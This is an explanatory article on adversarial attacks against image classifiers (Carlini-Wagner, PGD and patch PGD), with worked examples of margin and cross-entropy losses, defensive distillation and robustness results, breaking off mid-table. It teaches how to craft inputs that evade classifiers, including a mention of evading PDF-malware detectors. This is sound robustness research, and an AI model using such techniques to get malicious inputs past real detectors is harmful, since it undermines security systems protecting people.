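# Carlini-Wagner, PGD and patch-restricted PGD attacks on image classifiers: how they optimise and what perturbations they produce

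## Image classifiers, confidence scores and adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label, usually while people still see the original object in it. The classifiers here are neural networks. The attacker calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel value, changes them all slightly, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways of doing this, and a variant of PGD changes only one patch of the picture.

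Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) ran all three attacks on a single photograph to demonstrate secml, their open-source Python library for testing the security of machine-learning systems. The photograph shows a race car, but after the attacks a network labels it "tiger".

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales them to between 0 and 1. The race car demonstration uses ResNet-18, which takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so an image x is a list of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* gives this input size.

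The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results up and applies a simple non-linear function. Training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, set the weights of ResNet-18 beforehand. The attack keeps those weights fixed and changes only the image.

What comes out at the far end is a raw score for each of 1,000 classes. These scores are the logits, written Z(x), and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into something that behaves like a set of probabilities:

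confidence in class i = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, and the confidences sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest confidence. It also has the highest logit, because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

A much smaller network with three classes might compute logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a race car.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Confidence |
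|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Sports car | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Tiger | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The exponentials add up to 64.71, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The confidences depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them. A logit lead of 3, such as race car has over tiger, always makes the confidence about 20 times as high.

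The output of this formula is called "confidence", but a high value does not mean the label is right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered images of handwritten digits, and one network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Gradients and white-box access

An attacker who wants the label "tiger" needs to know which changes to the pixels would raise the tiger logit. For each pixel value, the partial derivative of the logit is the rate at which the logit changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient of the tiger logit with respect to the image is the list of these derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 inputs.

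Suppose an image has four grey pixels, and the slopes of the tiger logit with respect to them are 2, −3, 0.5 and 1. Brightening the first pixel by 0.3 and darkening the second by 0.4 then raises the logit by roughly 2 × 0.3 + (−3) × (−0.4) = 1.8. This estimate holds only close to the starting image, because the slopes change as the pixels do, so the attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each one.

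Computing the gradient takes little computation for anyone who has the weights. A network is a long chain of simple functions, so the chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the whole from the derivatives of the links. Backpropagation applies this rule layer by layer, from the output backwards. In training, it computes derivatives with respect to the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation one stage further, to the pixels. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) gives the resulting formula for a network with one hidden layer. Each pixel's derivative is a sum of products, and every product has network weights among its factors, so the formula can't be evaluated without them.

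The attacks are "white-box" because they use the model's architecture and weights to compute the gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term to attackers with full knowledge of a system, including its training data, but the architecture and weights are enough for the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes the attacker has both. The race car demonstration meets this assumption because anyone can download the weights of ResNet-18.

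Many deployed systems keep their weights private, but this gives limited protection because an attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting image on the real target. Biggio and colleagues tested a version of this on software that detects malicious PDF files. Substitutes trained on only 100 files let them evade the real detectors almost as often as full knowledge of those detectors did. According to NIST, white-box attacks are also worth studying because they show how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary.

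### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, prefer "error-specific" and "error-generic" because earlier security research had used "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, but "targeted" and "untargeted" are still the usual terms.

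In the three-class example, the logit for sports car is 2 below the logit for race car, and tiger's is 3 below, so an untargeted attack might well stop at "sports car", a mistake that few people would find alarming. The gap in logits is only a rough guide, since how far the pixels must move also depends on the slopes. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful than targeted ones. Running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the image closest to the original always gives an untargeted result.

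Making the network label the race car picture as a tiger is a targeted attack. The source class is race car, the label the network assigns to the clean picture, and the target class is tiger.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation δ is the adversarial image minus the clean one, pixel value by pixel value. Attacks differ in how they measure it, and Carlini and Wagner list three measures in wide use:

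- the L0 size is the number of pixels that changed at all;
- the L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- the L∞ size is the largest change to any single entry, ignoring sign.

For the four grey pixels above, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Two pixels changed, so the L0 size is 2. The L2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ size is 0.4. A perturbation that raises all four pixels by 0.25 also has an L2 size of 0.5, but its L0 size is 4 and its L∞ size is 0.25. Limiting one measure can thus still let the others vary fairly widely, and the choice of measure has a large effect on what the perturbation looks like. The largest size that an attacker allows is the budget, ε.

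When measuring L0 for colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, whereas some other work counts each changed colour value separately. They also acknowledge that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. One perturbation can be much more visible than another of the same L2 size.

A very small L∞ budget can still change a classifier's scores greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that if a score depends roughly linearly on its inputs, an attacker can shift every input by the same tiny amount, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative, so that all the effects add up. Suppose a network has 150,528 inputs and the gap between the tiger and race car logits has an average absolute slope of 0.01 per input. A shift of 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, then moves the gap by 150,528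 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, nearly twice the 3 points that separate the two classes in the example. Real networks are only approximately linear, so this calculation just illustrates the scale of the effect. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ size stays the same.

### Two losses for the attacker to minimise

A gradient-based attack needs one number to push down, and that number is its loss. Two choices recur. Write t for the target class.

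The margin loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit:

margin loss = max over i ≠ t of Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ

With tiger as the target, the loss in the three-class example is 4 − 1 = 3. The attack succeeds once the loss drops below zero, because the target then has the highest logit. Biggio and Roli define the targeted attack this way, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a modified form of this loss.

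The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the target's confidence. Here it is −ln(0.042), or 3.17. Most classifiers learn by minimising this loss for the correct class, whereas an attacker minimises it for the wrong class.

Suppose an attack moves the logits to 2.5 for race car, 1.5 for sports car and 3 for tiger. The confidences become 0.331, 0.122 and 0.547, and the label is "tiger". The margin loss has fallen from 3 to −0.5. The cross-entropy loss has fallen from 3.17 to 0.60, but it doesn't change sign when the target wins. If it is below ln 2, about 0.69, the target has more than half of the total confidence and must have won. Above ln 2, whether the target wins depends on how the remaining confidence is divided among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, a target can in principle win with a confidence barely above 0.001, where the cross-entropy loss is still close to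 6.9.

The two losses also push on the logits differently. The slope of the margin loss is +1 for the leading rival's logit, −1 for the target's and zero for all others, so at the start of the example a downhill step is directed at lowering race car's logit and raising tiger's, without regard to sports car's. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is the class's confidence for each rival and the confidence minus 1 for the target, which gives 0.844 for race car, 0.114 for sports car and −0.958 for tiger. This loss pushes down every rival's logit, and the overall push weakens as the target's confidence rises. After the attack above, the slope for tiger has shrunk to −0.453, while under the margin loss it is still −1.

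### Where the attacks came from

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone attacked deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear classifier and leave it readable. In 2013, two groups independently found a general method, which was to write the attack as a constrained optimisation problem and use gradients to solve it.

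Biggio and colleagues came to it from computer security. Their classifier computes a score g(x) that is high for malicious inputs, and their attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ dmax

where x⁰ is the original input, d is a measure of distance and dmax is the budget. They reasoned that an input which only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop, since the defender can shift the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore goes as far past the boundary as the budget permits. In one demonstration they trained a linear classifier on 100 images of handwritten digits and altered a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7". The altered digit bore only a weak resemblance to a 7.

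Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks learn. They asked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to the label of x + δ being t, with every pixel value in [0, 1]

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected large changes to the background or the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy's group named such inputs "adversarial examples" and showed a set of unrelated photographs that the AlexNet network labelled "ostrich" after the change. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified.

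Biggio and colleagues fix the size of the change and seek the strongest misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues roughly reverse this problem, seeking the smallest change that causes a given misclassification.

Defences have since made these attacks harder but have not stopped them. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 30 ImageNet networks trained this way. On average, they label 73.1% of clean images correctly, about 8.5 percentage points fewer than comparable networks without adversarial training. Their accuracy falls to 46.7% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4/255. Four high-performing networks in a study by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, score between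 71.0% and 79.7% on clean images and between 42.2% and 62.3% under the same limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

The Carlini-Wagner attack follows the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, searching for a small perturbation by minimising its size and a misclassification loss together. PGD follows the approach of Biggio and colleagues. It uses gradient descent to reduce a loss and, whenever a step exceeds the perturbation budget, moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. PGD-patch takes the same steps but changes only the pixels inside a chosen region, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

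## The Carlini-Wagner attack: penalising the size of the change

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a network output the target class. Carlini and Wagner designed three versions, which measure the perturbation's size with the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The L0 and L∞ versions build on the L2 version. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks with this aim "minimum-norm" attacks. A tester who runs one on many images gets the size of the smallest perturbation found for each image, and can then calculate the network's accuracy at any size limit ε without choosing ε in advance.

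### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The attack starts from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, but it minimises the squared length, ‖δ‖₂². Squaring does not change which perturbation is shortest, and it makes the gradient simpler. The difficulty is the condition on the label. A label stays the same across whole regions of the space of images and then switches at a boundary, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent gets no direction from it. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class, and they add f to the quantity they minimise:

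minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value in [0, 1]

The trade-off constant c is a positive number that weights misclassification against perturbation size. Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a similar sum, but with the cross-entropy loss as the second term and c multiplying the distance, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*.

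Carlini and Wagner's choice of f is the margin loss with a floor under it:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Because f works on logits, Carlini (2016) instructs users of *nn robust attacks* to supply their network without its softmax layer. The margin parameter κ is zero or positive. With κ = 0, f equals the margin loss until the target class's logit reaches the highest logit among the other classes, and is zero from then on. Beyond that point f has zero gradient, so only the distance term affects the search, and it moves the image back towards the original. The search therefore settles close to the boundary between the two classes.

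A one-dimensional example shows what c does. Suppose the margin loss starts at 3, as in the race car example with three classes, and falls by 3 for every unit of L2 distance r that the image travels. Up to the boundary at r = 1 the attacker is minimising

r² + c · (3 − 3r)

The slope of this expression is 2r − 3c, so the minimum is at r = 1.5c. With c = 0.5, the image stops at r = 0.75, where the margin loss is 0.75 and the label is still "race car". With c = 2/3, it just reaches the boundary. Any larger c gives the same result, because f is zero past the boundary and moving further only adds distance.

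### The margin parameter κ

A positive κ lowers the floor, so the search continues until the target's logit leads every other logit by κ. In the one-dimensional example, κ = 3 moves the stopping point from r = 1 to r = 2 and raises the smallest c that works from 2/3 to 4/3. The perturbation is larger, but the misclassification is more decisive, which can help if the image must also fool a second network. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measure how small a perturbation can be.

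Attack software often calls κ the "confidence", although it is a difference between logits. *l2 attack*, a copy of Carlini's code for the L2 version, subtracts κ from the target's logit and counts the attack as successful only if the target still has the highest score. A lead of κ makes the target's confidence at least exp(κ) times that of any other class, but it does not determine the confidence itself. With κ = 5, the ratio is about 148. The target's confidence is then 0.993 if one other class has nearly all the remaining confidence, but only 0.129 if 999 other classes all have logits exactly 5 below the target's.

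### Searching for the trade-off constant

In the example, every c above 2/3 works equally well. In a real search, a large c makes the early steps follow the direction that lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance, so gradient descent may end at a boundary point farther from the original image. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the perturbations were then larger.

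Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases on MNIST, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best that any c produced, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The program finds this value by running the attack several times. It usually starts with a small c and raises it until a run succeeds. Then it tries a value halfway between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked, and repeats this as often as the user allows. According to the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a report on another attack library, the program keeps a new image only if it meets the target condition and is closer to the original than the best image so far, so the last c tried isn't necessarily the best.

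All this repetition makes the attack slow. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. They report that their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for L2, although none took more than a few minutes per image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes much lighter settings as common: 9 search steps, an initial c of 0.001 and κ = 0. Its experiments combine these with 50 iterations. Users can also fix c and skip the search, which the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) recommends for speed, but with a badly chosen c the attack either fails or changes the image more than necessary. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the number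 of iterations makes the attack impractical for adversarial training, which needs new attacked images throughout.

### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

The penalty handles the constraint on the label, but each pixel value must still stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compare three ways of enforcing this box constraint.

In projected gradient descent, the program takes an ordinary gradient step and then resets any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. This can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because they continue from a different image than the one they computed. In clipped gradient descent, the program lets values go past the limits but clips them inside f, so the network only receives valid images. A small change to a value far outside the range then has no effect on f, so the slope is zero and gives the optimiser no indication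 that bringing the value back would help.

The finished attack uses a change of variables. Each pixel value x gets a new variable w, which can be any real number:

x = ½ (tanh w + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can move w freely. The cost is that equal steps in w no longer produce equal steps in x. The derivative of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, and rearranging the definition gives tanh w = 2x − 1. Therefore

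dx/dw = ½ (1 − (2x − 1)²) = ½ (4x − 4x²) = 2x(1 − x)

This rate is highest, at 0.5, for a mid-grey value. It falls to 0.095 at x = 0.95 and about 0.02 at x = 0.99, so nearly white and nearly black pixels change slowly.

For a pixel at exactly 0 or 1, w would have to be infinite. Programs avoid this by shrinking the range slightly before they convert the image. The constant in *l2 attack* maps pure white to w ≈ 7.6. The optimiser has to lower w to about 2.8 to darken that value by one 8-bit step, 1/255. At 0.005 per step, this takes nearly a thousand steps in the same direction, so a short run leaves fully saturated pixels almost unchanged.

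### The Adam optimiser and repeated starts

To take the steps in w, Carlini and Wagner use Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced for training neural networks. Adam keeps two running averages for every variable, one of its gradient g and one of g². It corrects both for having started at zero, which gives m̂ and v̂, and then updates

w ← w − α · m̂ / √v̂

where α is the step size. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) After one iteration m̂ is simply g and v̂ is g², so the ratio is +1 or −1 for any variable with a nonzero gradient. Every such w moves by α, however steep or shallow its slope. With α = 0.005, a mid-grey pixel value changes by 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 in this first step, which is about two thirds of an 8-bit step. A value of 0.95 changes by less than 0.0005.

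The trade-off constant c has almost no influence on this first step. On the clean image δ is zero, so the squared distance has zero gradient and the whole gradient comes from c · f. Adam then cancels the gradient's scale, including the factor c. From the second step onwards the distance term also has a gradient, and c determines the balance between the two terms.

Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all produced perturbations of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations.

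An optimiser of this kind can get stuck in a local minimum, so it may not find the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by running the attack from several random starting points, drawn from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial image found so far. The result is still only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation. Scionis and colleagues point out that this is true of all minimum-norm attacks, and that different attacks often return different distances for the same image.

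### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner tested seven functions as f, including the margin loss. They paired each function with each of the three ways of enforcing the pixel bounds and ran every pair on 1,000 MNIST instances. The table gives the average L2 size of the change in successful attacks for randomly chosen target classes, with the success rate in brackets.

| Objective | Quantity to reduce | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
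|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy loss for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂ | Leading rival's confidence minus the target's, with a floor at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃ | Smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄ | Shortfall of the target's confidence below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f₅ | Another logarithm of the target's confidence | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
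| f₆ | Margin loss, with a floor at zero | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f₇ | Smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The two objectives based on logits, f₆ and f₇, always succeeded and needed the smallest changes. The lower figure of 3.22 for f₂ excludes the 56% of cases in which the attack failed, which were probably the harder ones. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with the change of variables its perturbations were about 25% longer than those of f₆. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven, but this is true only among the objectives that always succeeded.

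The table gives less support to the tanh substitution. With f₆, projected descent did slightly better than the substitution (3.41 against 3.47), and only clipped descent was clearly worse.

The printed formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that can't be positive, and the one for f₁ has the wrong sign, so the code must have computed something slightly different. Carlini and Wagner report an average L2 size of 1.76 for their finished attack on MNIST, about half the 3.47 in this test. They do not explain the gap, so the ranking of the objectives is more useful than the absolute sizes.

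### Why cross-entropy did badly

Carlini and Wagner argue that this happens because no single c suits cross-entropy for the whole search. A fixed c is useful only if the distance and loss terms stay roughly in balance throughout. To check the balance, they moved in a straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, so its confidence followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep later.

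Carlini and Wagner report that the loss has an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image. Each extra unit of plain L2 length adds 1 to the distance term, so c has to be about a million before moving away from the clean image lowers the total objective. (With the squared length, the search can always start moving, but the penalty stops it almost at once unless c is very large.) As the image approaches the boundary, the gradient grows by a factor of about 500,000. The same c then makes the loss far outweigh the distance term, and the search moves quickly towards misclassification by an unnecessarily long route. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f₄ was 10⁶.

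This explanation fits f₄ well, but it does not really fit cross-entropy. If p is the target's confidence, the slope of p with respect to the target's own logit is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. But cross-entropy is −ln p, and taking the logarithm divides that slope by p. With the minus sign, the slope of cross-entropy is therefore p − 1, as in the three-class example, and it is close to −1 on the clean image. The gradient formula in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) leads to the same result.

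The success rates support the same conclusion. With the change of variables, f₄ failed in 45% of cases and cross-entropy in none. Cross-entropy probably produces larger perturbations for another reason, possibly because it also lowers the logits of classes that were never close to being predicted, which makes the perturbation larger but does little to change the label.

### Defensive distillation and the vanishing gradient

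The choice between logits and confidences mattered most for a defence called defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed shortly before. It appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

confidence in class i = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

A high temperature makes the confidences more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, typically T = 100, and records the confidences it assigns to the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce these confidences at the same temperature. After training, the defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1.

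During training the network has to produce confident answers even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns logits that are about 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. At T = 1 the softmax no longer scales these logits down, so it saturates, giving one class a confidence of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0.

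Multiplying the logits of the three-class example by 100 gives 400 for race car, 200 for sports car and 100 for tiger. Tiger's confidence is then about exp(−300), or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores tiger's confidence as zero.

An untargeted attack that tries to raise the cross-entropy loss of the source class s now gets no direction. Croce and Hein write the gradient of that loss as

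∇loss = (pₛ − 1) ∇Z(x)ₛ + Σ over i ≠ s of pᵢ ∇Z(x)ᵢ

where pᵢ is the confidence in class i. With pₛ rounded to 1 and every other confidence rounded to 0, all the factors are zero. A targeted attack should escape this, because its factor for the target is close to −1. But a program that computes the softmax first and the logarithm afterwards has already lost the target's confidence to rounding, and the slope disappears with it. This would explain why the targeted attack of Szegedy and colleagues also stalled on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked again if they divided the logits by T before the softmax. The same repair did not help the fast gradient sign method, an older one-step attack, and they could not explain why.

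The margin loss avoids the problem because its slopes stay at +1 and −1 whether the logits are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100. Larger logits make f larger relative to the distance, but the search over c compensates. The attack succeeded every time on distilled networks. The average L2 size of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection, which seems fair, although the average size nearly doubled on CIFAR-10. When they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, it had practically no correlation with the distance.

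Saturation can also occur without distillation. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective without changing any of the classifier's labels. They add that an extreme logit scale could in principle hide the margin loss's gradient too, because the size of that loss also depends on the scale of the logits.

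Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the numerical errors to underflow, where a number is too small to store, and to the rounding of numbers that can be stored. They keep cross-entropy but first rescale the logits according to the gap between the two highest. They object to the margin loss because it ignores all the other logits, which may weaken an attack.

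*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose last layer is not differentiable everywhere. These networks resist the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, but a version adapted to that layer succeeds more often.

### Perturbation sizes on ImageNet, and the L0 and L∞ versions

In results published in 2017, Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with no defence, using 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly. The L2 attack always succeeded. The average L2 size of the change was 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for a random target class and 2.22 for the least likely class. DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack, needed an average change of 0.91 to produce any wrong label.

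An L2 size of 0.96 is very small for an Inception v3 input, which has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total. If the attack changed all of them equally, each would move by about 0.0019, less than half of one 8-bit step. Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds every value to the nearest step, which could undo much of the attack. Carlini and Wagner round the image and, if this spoils the result, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. The repair never failed, and their reported success rates include it.

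The L0 and L∞ versions need different methods because gradient descent handles those sizes poorly. The L0 size is a count, so it has no useful slope. The L0 version therefore runs the L2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of f to estimate how much it contributed, and freezes the changed pixel that contributed least. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. For random targets on ImageNet, it had to change an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels. The L∞ size has a slope only for the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent tends to shrink one entry while another grows, then do the reverse. To avoid this, the L∞ version penalises every entry above a threshold τ. It starts with τ = 1 and multiplies τ by 0.9 each time all the entries fit below it, until they no longer do. For random targets on ImageNet, the average L∞ size was 0.006, or about one and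 a half 8-bit steps.

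## Projected gradient descent: the strongest misclassification within a fixed budget

In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker sets a limit on the size of the perturbation and then looks for the lowest attack loss within it. For a target class t, the problem is

minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel value in [0, 1]

Here L is the margin loss, the cross-entropy loss or any other loss that falls as the target class's score rises relative to the others. ‖δ‖ is usually the L2 or L∞ norm of the perturbation. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for secml-torch (the successor to the secml library), also gives the untargeted version, in which the attacker maximises the loss for the correct class under the same limits.

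The Carlini-Wagner objective increases with distance, whereas PGD's objective doesn't depend on distance within the budget ε, so PGD keeps searching after the label has changed. In the one-dimensional example, the margin loss at distance r is 3 − 3r. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at the boundary, r = 1, while PGD with a budget of 2 continues to r = 2, where the target's logit leads by 3. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 3 also ends at r = 2, but it gets there by searching for the distance needed to reach the lead the attacker chose. With a budget of 0.5, PGD stops at a margin loss of 1.5 and fails, and the result doesn't show how much more budget it needed.

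### Maximum confidence or minimum distance

*Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd*, by Biggio, Demontis and Melis, describes PGD as a "maximum-confidence" attack. "Confidence" here means a lead in logits, as it does for κ.

In an earlier paper, *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), from the same research group, made the case for such attacks. They attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. The system crops an image of 128 by 128 pixels around an object. A network trained on ImageNet turns the image into 4,096 numbers, called features, and a simpler classifier uses them to score each object it was trained to recognise. One of the three classifiers they tried had a defence that rejected any image for which no object had a positive score. This tends to happen when the image's features are far from those of all the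 training images.

A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the image crosses a decision boundary. The image's features may well be in a region with hardly any training data, where this defence can reject the image. A larger budget lets an attack move the features among those of the target class's own training images. Changing the final classifier cannot separate them, so the defender has to retrain the network underneath.

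Melis and colleagues measured accuracy at a series of increasing L2 budgets, on 28 objects and on a subset of 7. At small budgets, the defended classifier was more accurate than on clean images, probably because it immediately rejected slightly altered images. As the budget grew, its accuracy also fell, though usually more slowly than the other classifiers' accuracy. Testing only small perturbations would have made the defence look much better than it was. The underlying weakness was in the network that computes the features. For perturbations with an L2 size of 10, random noise moved the features by 0.022 on average and adversarial noise by 2.386, more than 100 times as far.

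*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) argues that accuracy at a single preset ε is often a bad measure of robustness, and that the smallest successful perturbation for each image is more informative. Melis and colleagues partly avoid this objection by testing many budgets, but each needs a separate run.

PGD can also be used to find minimum perturbations, by running it at several budgets and keeping the smallest one that works. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this when it compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. An attack scores 100 if it matches, on every image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, scored 92.9 for L2, level with the best attack designed to find minimum distances, and 97.5 for L∞. Two implementations of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner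 attack scored only about 62.5. The comparison disadvantages the Carlini-Wagner attack, though, because it limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the network, far fewer than Carlini-Wagner's usual settings require.

### One iteration: gradient, step, projection

Each iteration of PGD has three parts. The program computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step downhill, and moves the image back inside the limits if the step has taken it out. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, write this in a general form:

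u = x − η · s(g)

x ← P(u)

x is the current image, η is the step size and P is the projection. The function s turns the gradient into a direction, and the choice of s is one of the main differences between versions of PGD. In the simplest version, s(g) = g.

Another option is to take the step that lowers the loss most for its size, assuming that the loss is roughly linear nearby. The best step depends on how the attacker measures size. Under L∞, it is the equal shift of every input that Goodfellow and colleagues described, so s(g) = sign(g), a list of +1s and −1s. Under L2, the best direction is the gradient divided by its length, s(g) = g / ‖g‖₂, so pixels with gradients of larger magnitude move further.

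The projection works on the perturbation δ = u − x⁰, where x⁰ is the clean image. For an L2 budget it is

δ ← δ if ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and otherwise δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

and for an L∞ budget it is

δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)) for every entry i

The set of images within the budget is called a ball, although for L∞ it is a cube. The L2 projection shrinks every entry of the perturbation by the same factor, which changes its strength but not its pattern. The L∞ projection reduces the entries that exceed the limit and leaves the others unchanged. The program then clips the pixel values to [0, 1], which is the projection onto the box constraint.

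### Two iterations on two pixels

Suppose an image has two grey pixels with values 0.4 and 0.9, and the margin loss for the target is

1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

The gradient is (−3, −4) everywhere, so brightening either pixel helps the attacker. The L2 budget is 0.3 and the step size η is 0.05. Each plain gradient step therefore adds 0.15 to the first pixel and 0.20 to the second.

| Stage | δ | L2 size | Margin loss |
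|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Iteration 1: step | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.25 | |
| Iteration 1: ball | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.25 | |
| Iteration 1: box | (0.15, 0.10) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Iteration 2: step | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.42 | |
| Iteration 2: ball | (0.212, 0.212) | 0.30 | |
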